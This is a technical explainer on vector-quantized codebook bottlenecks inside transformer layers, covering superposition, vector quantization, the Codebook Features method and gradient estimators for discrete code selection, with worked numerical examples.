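# Vector-quantized codebook bottlenecks inside transformer layers

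## Hidden activations, mixed features and vector quantization

A vector-quantized codebook bottleneck is a layer that replaces a neural network's hidden activation (the vector of numbers that part of the network produces for one piece of input) with one vector, or the sum of a few vectors, from a learned, finite list called the codebook. Each vector in the codebook is called a code. For a given input each code is either on or off, so a person can describe the layer's state by listing the few codes that are on. An ordinary activation is a list of a thousand or so decimal numbers, which is hard to interpret by eye. A codebook could replace any of several kinds of internal vector in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and it matters which one is chosen.

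### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, and this vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every token has its own. In small models the stream may have hundreds of dimensions, in large ones tens of thousands. A layer does not overwrite the stream. It computes something from it and adds the result back, first through a set of attention heads and then through an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron):

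$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_i \text{head}_i, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream of each token up to the current one, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and projects the average into the current token's stream. The weights depend on how well the current token matches each of the others. This lets the first digit of a number affect what the model computes at the second. The vectors inside a head are small, often 64 or 128 numbers long. An MLP block takes only the current token's stream as input. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and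 multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so quantizing one component's output restricts only what that component contributes and leaves the stream itself continuous. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) placed their codebooks on these outputs partly because an intact residual stream makes deep networks easier to train.

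Training pushes the model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loss over a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4: it is as uncertain as someone choosing fairly among four options. One of the models that Tamkin and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles, with 410 million parameters and no codebooks, had a loss of 2.41, which is a perplexity of about 11. Small differences in loss are larger than they look, because a rise of 0.1 multiplies perplexity by about 1.1. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide the same text into the same tokens.

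### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious way to study an MLP block is to pick a neuron, collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that it seems to work rarely in large language models. In a typical case described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The method is unsuitable for individual coordinates of the residual stream, because they have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every connected matrix to match would change the coordinates but leave the model's behaviour identical.

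The leading explanation is superposition. Suppose a network represents each feature of its input, such as "this word is a month", as a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. So a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

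Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. It registers at about −0.81 on the other two features, but this doesn't interfere with them because the network's output function sets negative numbers to zero.

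It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models. The same paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, still lists superposition as a hypothesis. Superposition does fit what people find when they look at neurons, and much of the work on reading activations starts from it.

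A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to separate the features mixed together in a frozen language model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results, and the SAE is trained to make this sum close to the original activation. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each is supposed to stand for one feature. A feature can vary in strength, for example from 0.3 for one token to 7 for the next. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, and note that by mid-2024 it had been applied to models with billions of parameters. The SAE doesn't change the language model, so any part of an activation it fails to reconstruct still affects the model's later layers without appearing in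 the SAE's features. A codebook bottleneck instead builds the constraint into the model, so later layers receive only the codes from that component.

### Vector quantization

Codebooks come from signal compression. Tamkin and colleagues take the technique from a 1984 article by the electrical engineer Robert Gray. The simplest way to digitize a sound wave is to round each sample to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Vector quantization (VQ) rounds several samples together. Gray's *Vector Quantization* defines a quantizer as an encoder, which maps an input vector to an index between 1 and $M$, and a decoder, which maps the index back to a vector. The codebook is the set of $M$ vectors the decoder can produce. The error this introduces is called distortion, and is most often measured as the squared distance between the input and its replacement. For a fixed codebook, the best encoder searches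 the whole list and picks the nearest entry.

Lecture slides from Binghamton University have an example small enough to do by hand. The codebook has four two-dimensional codes, and each needs a two-bit index:

| Index | Code | Squared distance from (0.75, 1.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−2, −2) | 18.26 |
| 01 | (−1, −1) | 8.22 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 0.14 |
| 11 | (2, 2) | 2.10 |

The signal is 0.75, 1.27, 1.78, 2.11. The encoder takes the samples in pairs and sends a two-bit index for each pair, so it encodes the four real numbers in four bits. The first pair, (0.75, 1.27), is closest to (1, 1), so the encoder sends 10. The second pair, (1.78, 2.11), is closest to (2, 2), so it sends 11. The decoder looks up the two indices and outputs 1, 1, 2, 2.

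Placing all four codes on the diagonal saves bits. Neighbouring samples of a smooth signal tend to be close in value, so a pair like (−2, 2) hardly ever occurs. Rounding each sample separately to the same four levels would take four bits per pair instead of two, and most of the sixteen combinations would represent pairs that the signal seldom contains.

Lloyd's algorithm, better known in statistics as k-means, fits a codebook to the data by alternating two steps. It first assigns each input to the nearest code, which is the best encoding for the current codebook. It then moves each code to the mean of the inputs assigned to it, which gives the best codebook for those assignments under squared error. For example, if only (0.75, 1.27) and (1.05, 0.93) were assigned to the code (1, 1), that code would move to (0.9, 1.1). The average distortion on the training data can never increase, but the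 algorithm can settle on a codebook that is not the best one, so the starting codes matter.

*A Partial Hstry of Losy Compression* (Gray, 2015; the missing letters are deliberate) dates the basic ideas to the 1950s and follows them into speech coding. Early systems produced understandable speech at 2,400 bits per second. In 1982, a coder using vector quantization produced good-quality speech at 800 bits per second for military and other secure uses.

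In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) judge the quantizers in current image models by the same two quantities, distortion and rate. The rate is the number of bits available, which is $T \log_2 K$ for $T$ selections from a codebook of $K$ entries. Doubling the size of the codebook therefore adds only one bit per selection, but doubles the number of entries the encoder has to search.

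### A codebook inside a neural network

In Gray's setting the signal is given and only the codebook adapts to it. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put a codebook in the middle of a neural network, where the vectors to be quantized are themselves learned. Their VQ-VAE (vector quantised-variational autoencoder) is a kind of autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. An encoder network turns an input $x$ into a vector $z_e(x)$. The model finds the nearest code,

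$$z_q(x) = e_k, \quad k = \operatorname{argmin}_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2$$

and passes that code to a decoder network in place of the encoder's vector. Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training the encoder takes a workaround, the straight-through estimator, which treats the quantization step as the identity when gradients pass back through it.

The encoder turned each 128 by 128 pixel image into a grid of 32 by 32 vectors, and the model replaced each vector with one of 512 codes. Each code takes 9 bits, so the grid takes 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer than the 393,216 bits in the original image. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a standard set of small images, van den Oord and colleagues measured 4.67 bits per dimension (lower is better), close to the 4.51 of the same kind of autoencoder with continuous latent vectors. An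 earlier method for training discrete autoencoders reached 5.14.

The speech experiments show more directly what codes might be useful for. The encoder reduced a recording to a sequence of codes 64 times shorter than the waveform. The decoder's output had the same words but a quite different waveform and altered intonation. Although the training data had no transcripts, the narrow bottleneck led the model to keep the content of the speech and discard much of the sound. This is encouraging for anyone who wants codes to match things people recognize, but the result is for whole recordings in an autoencoder. A language model's middle layers compute information for later layers to use, and that information may not be as familiar to people.

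### What limiting the choice is for

Whether the data are images, speech or something else, vector quantization limits what one part of a network can pass to the next to a choice from a finite list. This can greatly reduce how much information gets through. Tamkin and colleagues calculate that a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can carry 16,384 bits, while a single selection from 10,000 codes can carry at most 14 bits.

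Quantizing activations with a codebook has little to do with the more familiar "quantization" of language models, which compresses their weights. IEEE's *Vector quantization*, an overview of the field, also lists weight compression as an application, in which engineers replace blocks of a weight matrix with codewords so that the model fits on a small device. The weights are the same for every input, and the compressed model is meant to behave just like the original. A codebook for activations, by contrast, selects new codes for every token and is meant to change how the model computes. It also increases memory use, since a codebook of 10,000 codes with 1,024 numbers each adds about ten million parameters to the model.

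People have wanted this restriction for three separate reasons. Tamkin and colleagues wanted internal states that a person can read. They object that no feature in a continuous vector is ever truly off, so anyone tracing a computation has to consider every feature at once. They write on the Stanford AI Lab blog that the codebook "specifies all the states a network's layer can be in". A researcher can look up the passages where a code is on, guess what it stands for, and then switch it on to see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

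Another group of designs aims to let a network learn without forgetting. When a network trains on new data, the updates usually alter weights that its older abilities depend on. If each input selects only a few codes, and each code has its own stored value, then training on new data can be limited to the selected values. The codes do not have to be interpretable for this purpose.

The remaining aim is better generalization in networks whose modules send each other vectors. A module that receives arbitrary continuous vectors may fail when the sender produces one unlike any in training. If all messages come from a short shared list, the receiving module will have processed most of them during training, even when the situation as a whole is new.

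Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. A codebook could protect old knowledge well with codes that people can't interpret, and readable codes might still shift with every round of training.

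## How a codebook layer replaces an activation with a few codes

Tamkin and colleagues built a layer to make internal states readable. It compares an activation with every code in a codebook, picks the $k$ codes that match best, and passes on their sum.

### From activation to sum

The layer first applies layer norm, a standard operation in transformers. Layer norm subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Tamkin and colleagues found that this step improved accuracy and stability.

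The layer then computes the cosine similarity between the normalized vector $a$ and each of the $C$ codes:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The $k$ codes with the highest similarities are on, and all the others are off. If $S$ is the set of codes that are on, the output is

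$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The layer uses the similarities only to select the top $k$ codes. It then adds those codes without weighting them, so the $k$-th best match counts as much as the best. The codebooks had 10,000 codes by default, and $k$ ranged from 1 to 100.

Two dimensions and four codes are enough to see how this behaves. Take the codes (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), with $k = 2$. (The example skips layer norm, which would reduce any two unequal numbers to 1 and −1.) For the activation (2, 1) the similarities are 0.89, 0.45, 0.95 and −0.89, so the layer selects (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their sum is (2, 1), a perfect reconstruction. Other activations come out less well:

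| Activation | Codes selected | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (4, 2) | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (1.1, 0.9) | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The activation (4, 2) points in the same direction as (2, 1) but is twice as long. Cosine similarity ignores length, so both activations produce the same output and the difference in magnitude is lost. In the real layer, layer norm has already removed this difference. Storing a short and a long version of the same code, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), would not recover it, because both have the same similarity to every activation and the layer would have no basis for choosing between them.

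The row for (1.1, 0.9) has a different problem. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), which is much closer to the activation than (2, 1). The layer doesn't choose this pair because it scores each code separately. In *Composite Quantization for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Du and Wang (2014) also approximated vectors by combining several elements, but they selected the elements to make the combination accurate. Tamkin and colleagues describe their sum as very similar in spirit, except that all $k$ codes come from one codebook. Searching for the best combination would be impractical at their scale, since there are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ ways to pick 8 codes from 10,000.

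The layer also cannot select fewer than $k$ codes. The activation (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but (1, 1) is still the second-best match, so the layer adds it at full strength. Matches this poor should be rarer with 10,000 codes, but $k$ is the same for every token, no matter how much the component contributes. Tamkin and colleagues mention letting $k$ vary with the input as a possible improvement.

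Except at exact ties, this small layer maps every point in the plane to one of four outputs: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 1) or (0, 0).

Gray's quantizer picks the code with the smallest squared distance from the input. For $k = 1$, picking the code with the highest cosine similarity gives the same result if all codes have the same length, but can give a different one if their lengths differ. The software that Tamkin and colleagues released lets users choose the similarity measure.

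### Where the codebooks sit

The largest model in the experiments comes from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. It has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and its residual stream is 1,024 numbers wide. In a head, the codebook replaces the weighted average, here 64 numbers long, before the output projection (a matrix, $W_O$) turns it into 1,024 numbers for the stream. Since the projection is linear,

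$$W_O \sum_{i \in S} c_i = \sum_{i \in S} W_O c_i$$

so each code in a head adds the same 1,024-number vector to the stream every time it is on, whatever the text. A researcher could compute these vectors once, in advance. For an MLP block the codebook comes after the whole block, and its codes are themselves the vectors that enter the stream.

When each head has its own codebook of 10,000 codes, the model has 384 codebooks and 3.84 million codes. At $k = 8$, each token activates 3,072 codes across the model. The MLP version has only 24 codebooks, but at $k = 100$ each token activates 2,400 codes. A reader has to know which component to look at, because the full list of active codes is long even though each head contributes only eight. Either version adds about 246 million parameters to a model that had 410 million.

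The residual stream has no codebook. This makes training easier and limits what each codebook has to represent. A codebook on an attention head has to represent only what that head adds, whereas one on the stream would have to represent everything the model has computed about a token so far, including which token it is, with just as few codes. The released software can also quantize the stream by putting a codebook on the output of a whole transformer block, but the language models that Tamkin and colleagues describe have their codebooks on heads and MLP blocks.

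How completely the codes describe a model depends on which components have codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on both the heads and the MLP block in one version of a small model trained on *TinyStories*, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. Apart from constant terms, the residual stream in that version is its starting value plus a fixed vector for each active code, so the list of codes determines it exactly. The large Wikipedia models have codebooks on the heads or on the MLP blocks, but not both. In the attention version, every MLP block still adds an unrestricted continuous vector that the list of codes does not describe.

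### Grouped codebooks

MLP blocks were harder to quantize than attention heads. The models with MLP codebooks generally performed worse, and raising $k$ helped less and less. This is likely because an MLP code has to match 1,024 numbers, while a head code has to match only 64.

Tamkin and colleagues got better results by cutting the MLP activation into 16 equal chunks and giving each chunk its own smaller codebook, which they call grouped codebooks. The layer selects codes for each chunk as before, then joins the 16 results end to end. The idea is product quantization, which Jégou, Douze and Schmid developed in *Product quantization for nearest neighbor search* (2011) to find similar vectors in a large collection. They split the space into low-dimensional parts, quantized each part separately, and stored a vector as the short list of resulting indices.

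We can use the four codes from the earlier example for both halves of a four-number activation, this time with $k = 1$. The activation (2, 1, −1, 3) splits into (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The best matches are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the output is (1, 1, 0, 1). Four choices for each half give 16 possible outputs. An ordinary codebook would need 16 four-number codes to produce as many, or 64 stored numbers, while two separate codebooks of four two-number codes need only 16 stored numbers. The saving grows quickly with codebook size, since two codebooks of 100 codes each allow 10,000 combinations.

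Setting the learning rate for the codes ten times higher than for the rest of the model raised the grouped version's accuracy by 4 to 5% and made training more stable. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that combining groups with a higher learning rate for the codes would help wherever a codebook has to handle a large vector.

However, grouping makes the codes harder to read. The grouped model selects 64 codes in each of 16 chunks, or 1,024 codes for an activation of 1,024 numbers. A reader has as many items to go through as in the original activation, although each item is a yes or no.

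The position of the cuts is also arbitrary in the output of an MLP block, which has no built-in divisions. Its coordinates are those of the residual stream, which have no special status, so a feature's direction will usually extend across many chunks, and representing it would take a code from each. Fine-tuning might rearrange the features to fit the chunks, but the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that it does. Attention heads are already separate units, so giving each its own codebook follows an existing division. (The software uses the same grouped layer for heads, with one group per head.)

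### The training recipe

Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into a pretrained model and fine-tune the original weights and the codes together. The Pythia model was pretrained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They then trained its codebook versions on Wikipedia articles for 20,000 steps of 24 passages each, or about 490 million tokens. They trained the *TinyStories* model, which has one layer and 21 million parameters, for 100,000 steps. Choosing the starting codes with k-means did not help.

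The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{codebooks}} \Big\lVert \text{sg}(a) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary language-model loss. It trains the whole model, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the code selection. The second is a reconstruction loss, the squared distance between a codebook's input and its output, weighted by $\lambda$. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats $a$ as a constant, so this term updates only the codes and does not train the rest of the model to produce activations that are easy to reconstruct.

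When $k$ is 1, the reconstruction loss pulls each code towards the average of the activations that select it, much like the second step of Lloyd's algorithm. When $k$ is larger, the loss pushes all the selected codes equally in the same direction. In the earlier example, the activation (4, 2) produced the output (2, 1), which is too small by (2, 1). Both selected codes would move slightly in the direction (2, 1) and keep growing until their sum matched the typical activation that selects them. If their sum were too large, they would shrink.

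Without the reconstruction loss, the codes tend to keep growing. Selection doesn't prevent this, because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores a code's length. The language-model loss can even encourage growth. Later components apply layer norm to the residual stream before using it, so a code's effect depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream. If making a code longer slightly improves the predictions, training lengthens it. Once codes elsewhere have grown too, their relative sizes are roughly back where they started, and lengthening a code can improve the predictions again. The reconstruction loss stops this by tying the codes to the scale of the activations they replace.

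Tamkin and colleagues presented a version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Its abstract describes the same approach and lists pronoun gender as another property that switching on codes can control.

### Whether the codes describe the original model

Fine-tuning all the weights raises a problem for interpretation, because the codes then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes could be fitted without changing the original model. This test was part of a set of ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient of a method at a time, all of which use codebooks on the attention heads.

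One ablation started from random weights instead of a pretrained model. Another froze the pretrained model and trained only the codes, using the original loss. The third also froze the model but trained the codes only to reconstruct its activations. Besides the two text datasets, the ablations covered *TokFSM*, a set of digit sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. The machine can move from each state to ten others with equal probability, so no model can reliably predict the next state. A prediction therefore counts as correct if the machine allows that move, and random guessing would score about 10%. For text, the score is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

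| Accuracy (%) | *TinyStories*, 1 layer | *TokFSM*, 4 layers | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 57.91 | 96.39 | 46.16 |
| Random starting weights | 55.67 | 52.35 | 38.53 |
| Frozen model, codes trained on the original loss | 47.08 | 58.48 | 31.22 |
| Frozen model, codes trained on reconstruction only | 51.73 | 43.44 | 28.35 |

The last row comes closest to describing the original model, because the codes there only imitate its activations. On Wikipedia text, this setup loses nearly 18 points compared with the full recipe. Errors probably accumulate in a deep model, because a head in the second layer receives inputs that the first layer's codebooks have already distorted, and the frozen weights cannot adjust. The one-layer model loses only about 6 points, which fits this explanation, although its dataset is also much easier.

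Training the codes on the original loss doesn't close the gap. On both text datasets, a codebook model trained from random weights did better than a frozen pretrained model with trained codes. So for text, letting the surrounding weights adapt to the codebooks helped more than pretraining did. *TokFSM* is the exception, and both models scored far below the full recipe there. Starting from pretrained weights matters a great deal on this dataset even though the training data are unlimited, which suggests that a model has trouble learning the task's structure when its activations already pass through codebooks.

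These numbers are rough. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings thoroughly for each ablation, which may be why reconstruction alone beat the original loss on *TinyStories*, when one would expect the reverse. The low score for random weights on Wikipedia is partly due to how little text that model was trained on. More codes per head might also help a frozen model, but would leave a longer list to interpret. Still, a gap of 15 to 18 points on Wikipedia is too large to attribute to tuning without evidence, especially since Tamkin and colleagues report that the full recipe usually lowers accuracy by less than 5%.

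The codes therefore describe a new model, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. This matters a lot to someone who wants to explain a model already in use, but not to someone who intends to use the codebook model itself, since its predictions depend on the codes. The fine-tuned model started from the original's weights and may still do many things the same way, but similar accuracy can't establish that, because two models can make equally good predictions by different internal computations.

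## Training through a choice that has no gradient

Gradient descent trains a neural network by computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work for code selection, because a slight change in an activation almost never changes which code the layer selects.

A codebook with two codes, 0 and 1, shows the problem. Activations below 0.5 become 0, and those above 0.5 become 1. If an activation goes from 0.70 to 0.71, the output stays at 1, so the derivative is zero. At exactly 0.5 the output jumps and has no derivative. *Compression Through Time* (2026) describes the same two faults in networks whose units output only the sign of a number. Larger codebooks have them too, because they divide the space into regions with a constant output. An activation practically never lands exactly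 on a boundary, so the derivative is almost always zero.

The residual stream of a codebook transformer has no codebook, so gradients could still reach earlier layers through it. But the weights that a head uses to compare tokens and compute its values affect the loss only through that head's codebook, and both matrices of an MLP block affect it only through the block's codebook. The zero derivative would therefore stop all of these weights from learning.

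### Copying the gradient past the codebook

The straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013, replaces the useless derivative with a made-up one. Write $h$ for the activation, $q$ for the code that replaces it, and sg for the stop-gradient operator. The layer computes

$$\text{output} = h + \text{sg}(q - h)$$

In the forward pass, this expression equals $h + q - h = q$, so later layers receive the code as usual. The backward pass treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative of the output with respect to $h$ is the identity, and $h$ receives the loss gradient at $q$ unchanged.

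The formula leaves the codes themselves without a gradient, since $q$ appears only inside the stop-gradient. van den Oord and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss of their VQ-VAE:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lVert \text{sg}[h] - q \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert h - \text{sg}[q] \rVert^2$$

The second term is the codebook loss, which pulls the selected code towards the activation. The third is the commitment loss, which pulls the activation towards the code. Each term trains a different part of the model:

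| Term | Weights before the codebook | Selected codes | Weights after the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | yes, by the copied gradient | no | yes |
| Codebook loss | no | yes | no |
| Commitment loss | yes | no | no |

A code that no activation selects gets no update from any loss term, which is one reason many codes fall out of use. The commitment loss is meant to keep the encoder's outputs from growing faster than the codes can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that their results did not change for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

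A moving average can take the place of the codebook loss. For each code $i$, the program keeps a running count $N_i$ of the activations that select it and a running sum $m_i$ of those activations. If $n_i$ activations select the code in the current batch, the update is

$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\, n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma) \sum_j h_{i,j}, \qquad c_i = \frac{m_i}{N_i}$$

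The moving-average update is the second step of Lloyd's algorithm spread over many batches, and it moves only the codes. For example, if a code at 1.0 has a running count and a running sum of 10, and 20 activations averaging 1.5 are assigned to it, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the count becomes 10.1, the sum becomes 10.2, and the code moves to about 1.01. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* that the simplest form of the moving average is equivalent to gradient descent on the codebook loss.

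Tamkin and colleagues changed this recipe in two ways for their language models. First, they pass the language-model gradient to the selected codes as well as to the activation. Writing the output as $q + h - \text{sg}(h)$ would do this, since its value is still $q$ but its derivative is the identity with respect to both $q$ and $h$. Second, they use no commitment loss. They found that letting the reconstruction loss also train the layer's input damaged the model's abilities. Layer norm already limits the size of that input, so the runaway growth that the commitment loss prevents is probably less of a risk here.

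### How the copied gradient goes wrong

Suppose the task loss is $(q - 0.6)^2$, with the same two codes. Code 1 has a loss of 0.16 and code 0 has a loss of 0.36, so code 1 is always the better choice. Start the activation at 0.55, already on the right side of the boundary, keep the codes fixed, and take steps of size 0.1:

| Activation | Code selected | Gradient $2(q - 0.6)$ | Next activation |
|---|---|---|---|
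| 0.55 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.47 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.43 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.55 |

The activation has returned to its starting value, so it will repeat the same cycle indefinitely. At code 1 the gradient correctly points toward a slightly smaller output, but the next code down is so much lower that it is worse. The layer selects code 1 in three of the five steps, so the copied gradient brings its average output to exactly the target of 0.6 without settling on the best code. Smaller steps would narrow the swings but not end them.

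A commitment loss can help if its weight $\beta$ is right. At $\beta = 0.25$, the first step goes to 0.49 instead of 0.47, and the activation keeps crossing the boundary. At $\beta = 1$, the pull towards code 1 outweighs the push away from it, and the activation settles at 0.6 with code 1 selected. Above $\beta = 1.2$, an activation that starts just below 0.5 gets stuck on code 0. These thresholds depend on the scale of the task loss. Training the codes would also end the loop, because code 1 would move down towards the activations that select it. But in a real codebook, many activations select each code, and it cannot move towards all of them.

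The estimator is inaccurate because it takes the gradient at $q$ but applies it at $h$. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) approximates the difference between the gradients at these two points as the curvature of the loss times the quantization error $q - h$. In the first row of the table, the curvature is 2 and the error is 0.45, which gives 0.9, exactly the gap between the copied gradient, 0.8, and the gradient at the activation itself, −0.1. Fang and colleagues show that, for smooth losses, the squared gap shrinks in proportion to the squared quantization error. A codebook that fits its activations well therefore makes the estimator more accurate, but an accurate estimator doesn't guarantee such a codebook. Huh and colleagues warn that the gap also becomes small after most codes have fallen out of use, because the encoder can easily match the few that remain.

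How closely an estimator matches the exact gradient at $h$ is a poor guide to how well it will train the model. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) tested the exact gradient on VQ-VAEs for images, computing it by running the network a second time without quantization. They judged the reconstructions by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. With 8,192 codes, the copied gradient gave an FID of 19.0 and the exact gradient 25.4. Their explanation is that the exact gradient trains the encoder for an ordinary autoencoder, while the decoder has to work with codes.

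### Drawing codes at random

The copied gradient keeps the hard choice and changes only the backward pass. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) contrasts this with smoothing the choice itself, so that it has a real derivative. The best-known way to do so is Gumbel-softmax. The model gives each code a probability $\pi_i$, adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to its logarithm, and computes

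$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i y_i c_i$$

Adding independent Gumbel noise $g_i$ to each $\log \pi_i$ and picking the code with the largest sum selects code $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The softmax replaces this choice with a weighted mixture of codes, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture comes to a single code. Noise of this kind can also be used to train sparse coders whose features are either on or off.

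A mixture of codes can reach a lower loss than any single code. In the two-code example, 60% of code 1 plus 40% of code 0 gives an output of 0.6 and a loss of zero. Van den Oord and colleagues had this problem with a related soft relaxation. When they trained from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the relaxation, so no quantization took place.

The usual remedy combines the two ideas by using the drawn code in the forward pass and the derivative of the soft mixture in the backward pass. In *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which turns human movement into codes for a language model, removing the hard forward pass raised the final reconstruction loss from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 of the 512 codes unused.

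The gradient of this combined method is biased, and the bias depends on the temperature. Suppose the layer selects code 1 with probability $p$ and code 0 otherwise. The expected loss is $0.16p + 0.36(1-p)$, which has a constant slope of −0.2, so $p$ should rise to 1. But the method uses the slope of the task loss at the code it drew, which is 0.8 for code 1 and −1.2 for code 0. At a high temperature, the derivative of the soft weights is about the same for every draw, so the average gradient is roughly proportional to $0.8p - 1.2(1-p)$. This is zero at $p = 0.6$, so training settles on selecting the worse code 40% of the time.

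At a low temperature, the soft weights change only when the noise brings the two codes close to a tie, and each code then wins about half the time. The average of 0.8 and −1.2 is −0.2, the correct slope. But near-ties are rare, so most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a huge one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a study of lower-variance estimators, describes this trade-off, in which lowering the temperature reduces bias but increases variance.

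Many training runs therefore start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) prefers Gumbel-softmax to the straight-through estimator because it trains more stably, but reports that lowering the temperature too quickly severely damaged performance.

Results on images are inconsistent. Fifty and colleagues compared Gumbel-softmax with the copied gradient on VQGAN, an image autoencoder trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. Gumbel-softmax gave a better FID in one setup (1.7 against 5.0) and a worse one in another (0.60 against 0.53). On the plain VQ-VAE with 8,192 codes, its FID was also worse, at 28.6 against 19.0.

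In a codebook transformer, memory would be an obstacle for training methods that store a value for every pair of activation and code. Huh and colleagues found that one stochastic method needed four times as much memory as the others because it stores the distance from every activation to every code. Tamkin and colleagues' attention model has 3.84 million codes and trains on about 25,000 tokens per batch, so a soft weight for every pair of code and token would take about 94 billion numbers per step.

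Adding noise to the activation before choosing the nearest code takes less compute. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian noise and then copies the gradient as usual. Its codes are extra vocabulary that a language model uses to write its reasoning, and they do not replace activations inside the model's layers.

### Keeping the codes close to the activations

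Huh and colleagues kept the copied gradient and proposed three changes to reduce its error by making the codes follow the activations more closely.

The first builds every code from its own vector plus a shift and a scale that the whole codebook shares:

$$c_i = c_{\text{mean}} + c_{\text{std}} \odot s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the code's own vector and $\odot$ denotes coordinate-wise multiplication. When the activations drift, updating the shared shift and scale moves all the codes with them, including those that no activation selected.

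Another change is to alternate between two updates, first fitting the codes to the current activations and then training the rest of the model on the task loss. Making eight codebook updates for each model update improved accuracy by 5.5% over making one.

The last change corrects a delay. The codebook loss moves a code towards where the activation was before the current step, so the code is always slightly behind. Huh and colleagues let the selected code take part in the task gradient as well:

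$$\text{output} = h + \text{sg}(q - h) + \nu\,(q - \text{sg}(q))$$

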